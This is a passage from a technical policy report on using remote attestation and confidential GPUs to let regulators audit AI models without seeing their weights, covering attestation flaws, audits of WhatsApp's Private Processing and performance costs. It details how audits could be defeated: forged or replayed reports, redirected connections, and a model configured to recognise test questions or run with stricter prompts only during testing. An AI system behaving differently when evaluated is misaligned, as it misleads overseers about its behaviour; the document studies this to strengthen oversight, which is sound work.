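The patch level needs particular care because compromised firmware can misreport its version. AMD's chips derive the signing key from a secret in the chip and the firmware's version numbers, so each patch level has its own key and certificate. Old firmware can report a newer version, but it can't sign with the newer key. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) found that an early version of WhatsApp's system relied on the version stated in the attestation report instead of the one in the certificate. The system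 also lacked a nonce, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have reused its report indefinitely. Meta fixed both faults before launch.

A regulator will also want to show its evidence to others, such as a court. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design for a public agency that scores funding applications with a language model. For each application, the enclave would sign a record linking the hash of the submission, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, the time and the output. An appeal board could later check which model and rules the agency used without seeing either.

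The board did not choose the nonce, so the board would have to rely on the time in the record, and the host normally controls a virtual machine's clock. Meta deals with this by combining a counter the host can't influence with an authenticated time signal from the network. An audit record would need something similar, or a receipt dated by the regulator.

### What a valid report leaves open

A measurement identifies software but does not assess its quality. If the approved test program has a bug that marks dangerous answers as safe, every machine that runs it will produce a valid report and a wrong score. Bicakci likewise writes that attestation can show that the declared model and rules processed the unaltered input, but not that the resulting decision was fair or correct.

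The report also covers only the program's state when it was loaded. Köpsell, Ruzhanskiy and colleagues (2025) describe attestation as a way for owners to verify the initial state of their workload. If someone exploits a flaw in the program after loading, the register still holds the approved value, and a second report will match the first. Meta restarts its virtual machines regularly, which limits how long a break-in can last but doesn't detect one. The report also omits anything the enclave loads without measuring, such as a settings file.

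The attestation report also does not give the machine's location, because a genuine chip produces an equally valid signature whether it is in a neutral host's locked cage or the developer's workshop.

### Connections that lead to the wrong machine

A report doesn't identify a place, so the system must tie it to the connection that will carry the secrets. Most systems use TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic, and exchange the report while setting up the connection. Sardar, the TU Dresden researcher, led two studies of this arrangement using formal analysis, in which software searches a mathematical model of a protocol for ways to violate a stated security goal.

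The earlier study, Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, examined Intel's published method and a draft internet standard, and found that an attacker could divert a client to a different machine in both. The later study, which produced the seven failures already described, started from a version with that problem fixed. The seven methods used nonces, the server's public key and a value derived from the connection, alone or in combination.

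The flaw is publicly registered as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government entry, lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for running AI in enclaves, as affected on both AMD and Intel hardware. An attacker must first obtain the temporary private key that the enclave created for the connection. This is a substantial requirement, since enclaves are designed mainly to protect such keys. However, the attacker does not always need physical access. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, point out that poor random numbers could make the key predictable.

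The vendors' responses varied:

- Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026. According to *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, version 0.9.0 fixes the flaw with a redesigned exchange. Cocos AI published two more advisories in August, both rated critical, for other faults in its attested connections.
- Privasys, which makes software for attested connections, abandoned the affected method in September and now attests after the connection is in place.
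- Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July for its product Contrast. Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast as vulnerable in September.
- Sardar and colleagues also listed Meta's system as vulnerable in September. Meta's white paper, last updated on 20 October 2026, still describes tying the report to the client's nonce and the server's public key, which is one of the seven combinations that failed.

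The Confidential Computing Consortium's own implementation was vulnerable too, and the Consortium archived it in July.

Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Anjuna has a commercial interest in confidential computing, but the distinction is correct, and it means that a software change can fix the problem. Sardar and colleagues describe attested connections as one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because this flaw's severity score, 7.5, is higher than those of several hardware flaws. That comparison is less persuasive because TEE.fail, which let its discoverers forge attestation reports, has no score, since nobody assigned it a vulnerability number.

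In an audit, redirecting a connection puts the test questions and model weights at greater risk than the result. A developer who diverted the evaluator's connection could read the questions, and an outsider who diverted the developer's connection could take the weights. The result is easier to protect because, at the end of the run, the enclave can request a final report from the processor that includes a hash of the result. Nobody can then change the result without invalidating the processor's signature.

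As a remedy, Sardar proposes attesting after the two sides have set up the connection, using a value that depends on the secret they now share. The IETF's *Application Layer Attestation* (2026) specifies a version of this, and Trail of Bits recommended the same draft after its work for Meta. Sardar says the proposal is still undergoing thorough formal analysis.

Standards are at an early stage. The vulnerable draft standard was withdrawn on 23 July 2026. The IETF working group responsible has adopted one document, on security goals and use cases, according to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page. A draft of that document, the IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), treats fresh evidence and a secure tie to the connection as essential goals. Two rival protocols remain individual proposals. One attests after the connection is in place, and the other revises the approach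 that Sardar and colleagues found insecure. A regulator that wrote "attested TLS" into its rules today would therefore have no finished standard to cite and would have to name the method itself.

The list of approved processors suggested for caged servers would also help here, because the attacker would then need a key from a machine on the list. Meta already records the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log.

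### Dependence on the chip maker and the verification service

The harm from a stolen key depends on which of the three AMD certificates it belongs to. A thief with one processor's key can forge reports from that processor. A thief with the intermediate key could certify any number of processors that do not exist, and one with the root key could replace the whole system.

Revocation, the chip maker's announcement that a key is no longer valid, helps only after someone has noticed the theft. Signatures made with a stolen key look the same as legitimate ones, so the theft may never be discovered. Revoking one processor's key affects one server, but revoking an intermediate key higher up the chain disables every legitimate server that relies on it, so a chip maker with large cloud customers would have reason to hesitate. Revocations can also be slow to take effect. Meta publishes its list of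 withdrawn software every three hours, but it builds the list of revoked AMD intermediate keys into the app, so the app needs some kind of update before it can recognise a new revocation.

A thief can also backdate a forged report. If the regulator stores each report as it arrives, it can at least reject forgeries that first appear after the theft becomes known.

A March 2026 draft among the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* calls it "unrealistic" to expect every relying party, such as a customer, to examine the evidence itself, and notes that relying parties typically leave this to a verifier. Chip makers offer verification as a service. In CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, a technical evaluation of confidential machines on Google Cloud, the testers used Intel's Trust Authority and NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service alongside open-source tools. A regulator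 that relied only on such services would be trusting the chip maker as both endorser and verifier.

The cloud company can also be part of the chain of trust. At an IETF meeting in July 2025, Sardar (2025) asked who owns the secret behind the virtual security chip in Microsoft Azure's confidential machines, and who signs its key. If the answer is Microsoft, a customer who checks that chip's reports is trusting the company that enclaves are supposed to keep out.

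WhatsApp does this step on the user's phone, without an outside service. But Meta writes the app, so users have to trust Meta to check its own servers honestly. A regulator would be in the same position if it accepted a verification tool from the developer it was auditing.

Sardar (2026) argues that confidential computing does not deliver European sovereignty, citing reliance on chip makers outside Europe and the possibility of supply-chain attacks. Sardar and colleagues quote a spokesperson for the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, who said that confidential computing alone cannot meet the requirements of digital sovereignty.

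### Remedies and their costs

**Using several vendors at once.** The regulator could repeat the same test on an Intel machine and an AMD machine and accept the result only if both agree. Someone forging the result would then have to defeat both companies' protections. This doesn't make the weights or the test questions any safer, because both machines hold them and a break in either one exposes them. The regulator also has to maintain two sets of reference values and patch rules, and small numerical differences between the machines can make the same model give slightly different answers even when nobody has tampered with it. The benefit against a government depends on where the vendors are based. Intel and AMD are both American, so pairing them does little for a European regulator worried about the US government.

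In a server that pairs an AMD processor with an NVIDIA GPU, each company vouches for a different part of the machine. A failure in either part can invalidate the test, so the pairing does not provide this kind of redundancy.

If the regulator runs its own verifier, it doesn't have to trust a separate verification service and can set its own minimum patch level. It would need engineers to follow security bulletins, collect certificates and update the reference values with every approved release. Even two or three full-time engineers would be a noticeable share of the staff in the AI Office's small evaluation unit.

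An independent verifier can also have security flaws. Keylime, an open-source verifier, used the same nonce for every request in one of its modes, according to Corgea's *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks*. An attacker with full control of a monitored machine could have collected good reports in advance and presented them after altering the machine. A regulator could reduce this risk by having a second team write a separate verifier and running both on the same raw evidence, though both would still depend on the chip maker's keys.

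**Open root-of-trust designs.** The design of the hardware that holds a chip's first key is usually a trade secret. OpenTitan, whose leading partners include Google and the non-profit lowRISC, publishes the design of a complete security chip. Caliptra, started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, publishes a smaller block that chip makers can build into a processor or GPU. Outside experts can search both designs for errors and back doors.

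Nobody can tell from a published design alone whether a particular chip matches it. Checking requires taking sample chips apart, which destroys them and leaves the untested ones in doubt. The manufacturer normally still certifies each chip's key, so a government that controls the manufacturer could obtain false certificates for an open design as easily as for a secret one. An open root of trust also would not fix the weakness in memory encryption that TEE.fail exploited. Caliptra, one such open root of trust, is part of the silicon, so it can't be added to processors already in use.

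A regulator's own verifier is the cheapest of the three remedies and the only one a regulator could adopt without new hardware or a second fleet of machines. The other two also require it, since somebody has to compare the two vendors' reports or check the certificates from an open chip.

### Readiness of remote attestation

Attestation works every day in commercial services, but Unmitigated Risk, a site whose author supports the technology, argues that attestation infrastructure "does not work at scale". The ratings below separate the signed report, which is well established, from the parts an audit would add.

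| Component | Adversary | Readiness | Scale and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed report with nonce, certificate and patch checks | Operator, using software only | In production use | Consumer services such as WhatsApp; needs current patches |
| Signed report | Owner, on its own premises | Not yet shown | Any scale; researchers have forged reports with physical access |
| Connection that provably ends at the attested machine | Operator who has obtained a session key | Shown only in research | At least one vendor has moved to attesting after connection, but formal analysis of the proposed standard is unfinished |
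| Verifier run by a regulator | Owner, with the servers at a neutral host | Not yet shown | A few servers for a test; the tools exist, but the regulator would need its own staff and reference values |
| Several vendors, or an open root of trust | State with influence over a chip maker | Not yet shown | Any scale; would need vendors under different governments, or a way to check finished chips |

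## Confidential GPUs: running large models under protection

The enclaves described so far protect an ordinary processor and its memory, but large models run on GPUs, which are separate devices with their own memory. A small model can run without a GPU. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Meta's Llama 2 inside Intel processor enclaves. With the 7-billion-parameter version on one processor, SGX reduced throughput by 5 to 6% and TDX by 6 to 11%. When few requests arrived at once, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token (a word or part of one) as the processor enclaves.

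The 70-billion-parameter version needed both of the server's processors, and each token took longer than 200 milliseconds, roughly the pace of a human reader. Memory bandwidth roughly accounts for this delay. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 GB, and the server has to read nearly all of them to produce each token. Its sixteen memory modules deliver at most about 614 GB a second, so a token takes at least 140 ÷ 614 = 0.23 seconds, even with the protection switched off. The server version of NVIDIA's H100 GPU reads its own memory at more than 3,000 GB a second.

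That fast memory is small, however. GLM-5.1, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has about 744 billion parameters. At one byte each:

744 × 10^9 parameters × 1 byte = 744 GB

One H100 holds 80 GB, and a standard server with eight of them holds 640 GB, less than the 744 GB the model needs at one byte per parameter. Eight of the newer H200s hold 1,128 GB, which leaves 384 GB for the working memory that grows with the number and length of conversations. At two bytes per parameter, the model would need 1,488 GB and would not fit on eight H200s. Protecting a model of this size therefore means protecting eight GPUs and the traffic between them.

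### How NVIDIA extends the enclave to the GPU

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes a design in which only the accelerator needs an enclave. The processor would pass along encrypted data it could not read. NVIDIA's design instead uses two enclaves, a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor and a confidential GPU.

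Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the GPU's protections. Each GPU is identified by a key fused into the chip. At start-up it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset. In confidential mode, the GPU also blocks the CPU and neighbouring GPUs from accessing its protected memory.

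The GPU and its driver, the software in the virtual machine that controls the GPU, then agree on encryption keys. Since the GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, the driver encrypts the data again and puts it in an ordinary shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it internally. Results return the same way, and the host has access only to encrypted data.

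The GPU computes on unencrypted data at full speed. The H100's main memory, which sits in the same package as the chip, is also unencrypted. Chrapek and colleagues write that Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper, encrypts this memory. But in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) of Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in enclaves, show it as unencrypted on both generations. The disagreement matters mainly for physical attacks.

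The GPU signs its own report, which covers its firmware and fused settings. CENSUS points out that the report doesn't cover the driver, and a malicious driver could interfere with the key exchange. The processor's report therefore has to include a measurement of the driver.

The driver also blocks work until someone marks the GPU as ready. According to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), a user can do this by hand, so a running model doesn't prove that anyone checked the GPU's report.

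### Joining two reports into one verdict

A valid processor report and a valid GPU report don't show that the two chips are in the same machine. A dishonest operator could pair a genuine confidential virtual machine with a report from a GPU in another building. The verifier therefore has to check the virtual machine first, then rely on the approved software inside it to check the attached GPU.

CENSUS, a security company, tried this in April 2025 on an early-access Google Cloud machine with Intel processors and H100s. Intel's verification service offers a combined check, but compatibility problems kept it from working on Google Cloud. The testers built the chain by hand:

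1. The client attests the virtual machine in the usual way, with its own nonce. The processor's report also contains the hash of a new certificate.
2. The client connects to the server that holds this certificate.
3. Software in the virtual machine checks that the GPU is in full confidential mode, creates a second nonce and obtains the GPU's report.
4. The client validates the result with NVIDIA's service, applies its own policy and uploads the workload.

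The core checks worked. But the client didn't choose the second nonce, so it has to rely on the software it checked in step 1 to show that the GPU's report is fresh. A forged processor report would therefore also undermine the GPU's report. This is why TEE.fail also defeated NVIDIA's attestation.

CENSUS also found that a newer NVIDIA driver than the one in the deployment guide crashed the virtual machine's operating system. A regulator would want both a fixed list of approved versions and prompt security patches, and the crash suggests that someone must test each combination of versions before approving it. The testers also found and reported a bug in Intel's verification service. They advise clients to compare the service's result with the original report.

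The combined check has since improved. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that combines Intel and H100 attestation and serves the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. But larger servers have more components to verify. In a protected eight-GPU Hopper server, the verifier has to account for the virtual machine, the eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them.

Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and uses a protected form of them in Private AI Compute, which handles some requests from its phones. If Google's Gemini models were audited on these TPUs, Google would be the developer, the cloud operator and the chip designer, so the root of trust would belong to the company under audit. The same concern would apply to the double-blind evaluations that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August if they relied on TPU attestation.

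### The GLM-5.1 timings

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1 on eight H200s hosted by Tinfoil. Its researcher Alejandro Tlaie and a colleague had already argued for secure outside access to models' internals in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025). In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), Tinfoil reports added time of 6.7% for ordinary inference and 33 to 38% for runs that recorded the model's internal activity. The article's table gives 33.4% for GLM-5.1, and the upper figure, 38.3%, appears to come from another model that the article doesn't name.

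The difference comes from traffic between the processor and the GPU. The processor sends the GPU a sequence of hundreds of operations for each token. Inference software normally avoids most of this traffic by recording the sequence once and replaying it with a single command, a technique called a CUDA graph. Pour Demain's recording tool, vllm-lens, adds code that copies out the model's activity at each layer. A replay would skip that code, so the tool turns replay off. Each operation then crosses the encrypted link separately, which adds overhead every time.

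McCann-Sayles and Verma separated the two effects with the unnamed model:

| Set-up | Unprotected | Protected | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Replay off, no recording tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Replay off, with recording tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

Turning off replay accounts for nearly all of the increase from 11% to 38%. It also made the run more than three times slower even without encryption. Evaluators who want faster access to model internals would benefit most from a tool that keeps replay on for the layers it isn't recording, which McCann-Sayles and Verma leave for future work.

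A second vendor's measurements support this explanation. At Confidential.ai, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, timed single commands on a Blackwell B200. Protection raised the time from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, which gives a simple estimate:

added time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

Asad and Grunseid then ran an artificial workload with about 181 commands per step. Protection made it 2.4 times slower when the processor sent the commands separately, but only 4% slower with replay. At 12 microseconds per command, the formula predicts that sending the commands separately adds about 2,170 microseconds per step, but the measured increase was 3,714. Asad and Grunseid treat 12 microseconds as a minimum, and they measured about 31 microseconds per command in an eight-GPU set-up.

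The GLM-5.1 timings still depend on Tinfoil's account, and both companies have a commercial interest in confidential computing. The most independent figures come from Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich, although Intel provided hardware for their study.

### Costs on other models and chips

| Model | Hardware | Workload | Cost of protection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | One H100 | Inference | 4–8% less throughput | Chrapek and colleagues |
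| Qwen3-8B | One B200 | Inference, standard software | 34–39% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen2.5-72B | One B200 | Inference, adapted software | About 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | Eight B200s | Inference, adapted software | About 3% less throughput; 14% with short answers | Asad and Grunseid |
| Kimi K2.6 | Eight B300s | Inference, standard software | 49–118% more time per token | Verma and Drean |
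| A 41-billion-parameter model | Eight B200s | Training | 13% more time per step | Asad and Grunseid |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Eight B300s | Fine-tuning all weights | 21% less throughput | Verma and Drean |

The large gap between the two single-B200 results comes mostly from software. After generating each token, the GPU sends it back to the processor. Normally this copy happens in the background while the processor prepares the next step, but under protection the processor has to wait for it, which leaves the GPU idle. Adapted software has a separate worker wait for the copy, so the processor can keep preparing the next step. Verma and Drean's high figures for Kimi K2.6 come from software without this change, and the worst were measured with a single user sending short prompts.

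Other results vary similarly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) reported a performance loss below 7% for most queries, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a clear delay for users and advised operators to measure each model separately. On the newer B300, Phala, another vendor, reports losses of 13 to 22% for models that use all their weights on every token and up to 25% for models that use only some. NVIDIA describes the loss on Blackwell as minimal, based on its own test with Qwen 3.5. A regulator shouldn't accept any of these percentages without knowing which software and workload were used to measure it.

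Even the higher overheads are tolerable for a safety test. An overhead of 33.4% would extend two weeks of computing to just under 19 days. But in the public service, the overhead continues for as long as the service runs. A developer with 10,000 GPUs would need about 300 more to make up for a 3% loss of throughput, and almost 5,400 more for a 35% loss. Until they had adapted their software, developers would therefore have good reason to resist a rule that required attestation for every public request.

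### Several GPUs in one server

Some papers from 2026 still describe protected work on several GPUs as unsupported. This is an understandable mistake, because NVIDIA added support for different chips at different times, but it is out of date.

NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode on Hopper assigns eight GPUs and their four switches to one confidential virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. According to a reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a physical attacker could compromise this unencrypted traffic, though the necessary equipment may be hard to obtain. During inference, NVLink carries mostly partial results computed from the prompts, so the evaluator's questions are probably more exposed there than the weights.

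Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink, the connection between GPUs. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes still listed a limit of one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine and described it as temporary. A later NVIDIA document, *Supported Platforms*, lists the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use, and both vendors' benchmarks from June 2026 include protected runs on eight Blackwell GPUs. Encryption slows large transfers between these GPUs by roughly a tenth. NVIDIA excludes Blackwell's switches from the trusted computing base, which prevents them from doing part of the arithmetic.

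These modes support training as well as inference. But in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, the software can't renew its encryption keys while the virtual machine is running. Each transfer uses one of a limited supply of numbers, and NVIDIA warns that the application will crash when they run out. The operator must restart the virtual machine before then, so a long job needs several attestations and a way to show that each session continued from the last.

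### Across servers

A developer can serve more users by putting a complete copy of the model on each of many servers. The servers don't need to exchange protected GPU data, so the existing eight-GPU modes are enough, although someone has to check every server's reports. A model too large for one server is harder to protect, and so is a training run that uses thousands of GPUs.

Large clusters normally let a network card read GPU memory directly. NVIDIA's confidential modes on Hopper and Blackwell block this, so data must pass through the CPU on both the sending and receiving machines. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB a second between protected single-GPU machines, compared with 40 GB a second without protection. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure work across multiple machines on Blackwell, but they consider it structurally harder.

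This would severely slow training. At two bytes per parameter, one full set of corrections for a 744-billion-parameter model is 1,488 GB. Sending it over one link would take about 37 seconds at 40 GB a second and more than eight minutes at 3 GB a second. Real training systems split and overlap these transfers, but they exchange data at every step, and training takes a very large number of steps.

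A standard called TDISP is meant to remove the detour by letting a GPU or network card join the enclave and exchange encrypted data with it directly. Every device on the path has to support TDISP, but Asad and Grunseid report that the necessary hardware and drivers were not yet shipping for the system they tested.

NVIDIA's newest design, the Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 GPUs and 36 processors in one rack. It encrypts every connection among them, according to VentureBeat, and NVIDIA says the rack is in full production. If the protection works as described, a model could run across far more than eight GPUs without leaving the protected area. NVIDIA lists producing one verdict for so many parts as a challenge in the programme entry for its talk at CC Summit (2026), an industry conference held in June. Frontier training would also need protected links between racks.

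### Readiness of confidential GPUs

Tinfoil runs all its models in enclaves, and Phala offers GLM-5.2 as a confidential service after testing it on eight H200s. These services support a high rating for inference on one server, but only for protection against the operator. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways of governing AI models in use and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The rating for running one model across many servers is the most likely to rise, once outsiders have attested and tested a complete Vera Rubin rack.

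| Scale | Adversary | Readiness | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU, inference | Operator, using software only | In production use | Current patches, and a processor report that covers the GPU driver |
| One server with eight GPUs, inference | Operator, using software only | In production use | NVLink is encrypted on Blackwell but not on Hopper |
| Many servers, each with a full copy of the model | Operator, using software only | In production use | Someone must check each server separately |
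| Many servers sharing one model | Operator, using software only | Not yet shown | Hopper and Blackwell lack fast protected links between servers |
| Training on one server | Operator, using software only | Shown only in research | Benchmark runs with up to 70 billion parameters |
| Frontier training | Any | Not yet shown | Needs fast protected links and joint attestation across thousands of GPUs |
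| Any of these | Owner, on its own premises | Not yet shown | A forged processor report also undermines the GPU's report |

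## Matching a measurement to known software

A measurement is a hash that identifies the software a server loaded, but it does not show what that software does. For example, a regulator cannot tell from the hash alone whether a testing program secretly records every question. To find out, someone has to read the source code and then show that this code produced the file the server loaded.

The chain from source code to running service has six links:

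1. Someone whom the regulator trusts reviews the source code.
2. The developer fixes the exact version of every outside library and build tool, usually by listing their hashes.
3. A build process that others can check turns the source code into the file that the server will load.
4. The builder publishes the file's hash as a reference value.
5. A transparency log records the reference value, so that nobody can later change or withdraw it unnoticed.
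6. The verifier compares the reference value with the measurement in the hardware's report, as part of the attestation sequence.

A service can have the last three links without the first three. The verifier then knows that the server runs the software the developer published, but nobody outside the company knows what that software does.

### From source code to a finished file

Building the same source code twice often gives two different files, because build tools insert the date or fetch the newest version of a library. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone with the source code can produce an identical file and compare hashes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three build stages: compiling the program, combining it with its libraries, and packaging the result for the enclave. Every stage must be reproducible, because a difference in any one changes the final hash.

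If the developer alone controls the build, the evaluator can't be sure that the finished program doesn't leak the test questions. If the build is reproducible, any party can make the official copy, because the others can build the program themselves and check that the copies match. Where a reproducible build is impossible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with the source code, or using an enclave program that a third party has built and vouched for.

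Comparison by analysis is weak protection against a deliberate back door. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), the full report of Trail of Bits' audit, warns that changing a single machine instruction in one program could be enough to add a back door.

An attested build offers another way to check the file. The build runs inside an enclave, which signs a record linking what went in to what came out:

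Record = Sign_k( H(source code), H(build tools), H(finished file) )

A regulator who trusts the enclave doesn't have to repeat the build. But a developer who has extracted the attestation key from its own server could forge the build record, just as it could forge a test result. The build therefore needs to run on the same neutral host as the test.

### How a log proves that an entry is present

A developer could give the regulator one reference value and the evaluator another, or quietly replace an old one. A transparency log is meant to expose this. Many logs use a hash tree, which combines entries in pairs until one root hash represents them all.

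The three-digit toy hash used earlier for the start-up register also works here. It multiplies the first number by seven, adds the second, and keeps the last three digits. Suppose four versions of a program, A to D, have the hashes 214, 580, 333 and 902.

- A and B: 7 × 214 + 580 = 2,078, which gives 078.
- C and D: 7 × 333 + 902 = 3,233, which gives 233.
- Root: 7 × 78 + 233 = 779.

The log's operator signs the root, 779. To prove that C is in the log, the operator sends the verifier two hashes: D's hash, 902, and the combined hash of A and B, 078. The verifier combines C's hash, 333, with 902 to get 233, then combines 078 with 233 to get 779. If C's hash were 334, the same steps would give 786, and the verifier would reject the proof. Proofs stay short as the log grows. For a million entries, the operator would send about 20 hashes.

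The tree also lets people check that older entries haven't been changed or removed. When the log held only A and B, its root was 078. Anyone who kept that number can ask for 233, combine the two and check that the result matches the current root, 779.

All of this assumes that everyone sees the same root. A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show each to a different audience, so a regulator should store every signed root it receives and compare them with the roots others have received. When Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's log, Cloudflare, the internet company that keeps the log for Meta, signed each new version without linking it to the previous one. The two companies could together have rewritten the log's history, and an outsider would have had to compare every version to notice. Hess and colleagues recommended linking the versions and eventually moving to a hash tree. Meta left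 the issue open, replying that the attack would require two separate companies to cooperate and that future versions would allow cryptographic checks.

A log entry is only a hash, so outsiders also need the software itself. Hess and colleagues advised Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging a software image and releasing it. They judged Meta's service by "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may run for a while as long as someone is likely to discover it later. A regulator would want the software reviewed before relying on a test result.

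### What the measurement must cover

In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave starts with a general-purpose loader that works with many models. The loader's hash would therefore be the same whether the server went on to run model M or a more cautious related model. The weights, instructions and settings arrive later, so the loader has to hash each of them and add the results to the evidence.

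| Component | What the developer or host could change if the measurement left it out |
|---|---|
| Start-up files and hardware descriptions | The operating system could run hostile code or give a fake device access to protected memory |
| Configuration files | Logging could be on, or a different program could start |
| GPU driver and firmware | Data could go to an unprotected GPU |
| Inference code | The program could recognise test questions and handle them differently |
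| Safety filters | The test could run with stricter filters than the public service |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before each conversation) | The model could have more cautious instructions during the test |
| Weights | A different model could answer |

A folder's hash has to cover the names of its files as well as their contents. WhatsApp's system hashed each file in a folder of weights or prompts, then hashed the results in alphabetical order of file name, but left out the names themselves. In an example from Hess and colleagues, a folder contains one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones. Someone could rename the files so that the service ignored the long-conversation prompt and used the short-conversation prompt in its place, without changing the folder's hash.

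Hess and colleagues rated this flaw as low severity, and Meta left it unfixed. Meta replied that these files cannot carry executable code and that internal controls make the attack harder. That answer is reasonable if the concern is leaked messages, but in an audit, swapping a prompt or weights file would itself be the fraud.

### Hashing the weights that actually run

Developers often convert a model's weights to a less precise number format so the model uses less memory and runs faster. If the loader hashes the original file and then converts the weights, the hash doesn't identify the converted weights the GPU uses.

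A toy model with three weights shows the gap. It multiplies the first weight by three, adds the second, subtracts the third, and refuses a request if the result is positive. The conversion rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a chosen step.

| Version | Weights | Result | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved file | 0.26, 0.74, 1.31 | +0.21 | Refuses |
| Converted with a step of 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | +0.5 | Refuses |
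| Converted with a step of 0.6 | 0, 0.6, 1.2 | −0.6 | Answers |

The two converted models behave differently even though both come from a file with the approved hash. Rounding usually has a much smaller effect in a real model, which has billions of weights, but a developer with something to gain could look for a conversion that changes particular behaviours.

A hash of the loaded weights would need to cover:

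- every value in the form the GPU will use, with its number format and rounding steps;
- the name, shape and position of each block of values, including which GPU holds it;
- any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that alter the model's behaviour;
- the vocabulary file that turns text into the numbers the model reads.

The loader would have to compute this hash after the last conversion and before the first question, and then prevent further changes. GLM-5.1 occupies 744 GB at one byte per parameter, so a processor core that hashes 2 GB a second would take a little over six minutes to hash it, and several cores could share the work.

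Managing the reference values would be harder because the same model has a different layout on eight GPUs than on sixteen, so it would have several valid hashes. The developer could instead publish the hash of the original file and have the enclave record it alongside the hashes of the conversion program, its settings and the loaded result. If the conversion always gives the same output, anyone entitled to hold the weights could repeat it and check that the loaded result came from the original file.

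### The audits of WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta hired Trail of Bits to examine the enclaves that run AI features on WhatsApp messages. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the work in February 2025, with access to the source code and the deployed machines. They assumed the attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access, though they didn't attempt any physical attacks. They found 28 issues, eight of them high severity.

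Two of the eight involved inputs that the measurement left out. An employee with control of the host could have used a hostile configuration file, or false descriptions of the machine's hardware, to run code inside the enclave while its report remained valid. Meta now restricts what the configuration file can contain and includes the hash of the hardware descriptions in the launch measurement.

In three other cases, the system did not check evidence properly. It accepted the firmware's patch level without verifying it, did not check any report from the GPUs, and treated entries from unmonitored test logs as if they came from the main log. The sixth issue was the missing nonce described earlier, which meant an old report could pass as a new one. Meta fixed all six. Its October 2026 white paper describes a virtual machine that compares the GPU's report with NVIDIA's reference values and shuts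 down if they don't match.

Meta only partly fixed the other two high-severity issues: reports were not tied to machines known to be Meta's, and nobody outside Meta could reproduce the software. When the audit began, someone at Meta manually compiled the program that starts the virtual machine, and the system fetched it from internal storage. Hess and colleagues concluded that a single engineer could have added malicious code that even Meta's security staff would probably never find. Meta has since automated its builds and keeps records of where each component came from. This improves its internal control, but at the final review outsiders still could not verify the images from source code alone.

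Before launch, Meta had fixed 16 of the 28 issues, partly fixed four and left eight open. Trail of Bits rated all eight as low or informational severity, and Meta gave a reason for each. But those ratings reflect the risk to users' privacy. Two of the eight, the missing file names and the unlinked log, would matter more to a regulator who suspects Meta itself.

Confirming that a check exists is not enough, as one of the fixed issues shows. When the auditors altered a file so that it no longer matched its log entry, the checking program reported an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway. Trail of Bits writes that negative testing (deliberately supplying bad inputs or broken components) could have caught many of the problems.

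NCC Group, another security company, spent 115 person-days assessing the same service. Its *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16. In one of the most notable, an attacker could keep using an old image with known flaws because its log entry never expired. Trail of Bits found the same gap but graded it as informational. Log entries for these images now expire after three weeks.

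### The review of Google's Private AI Compute

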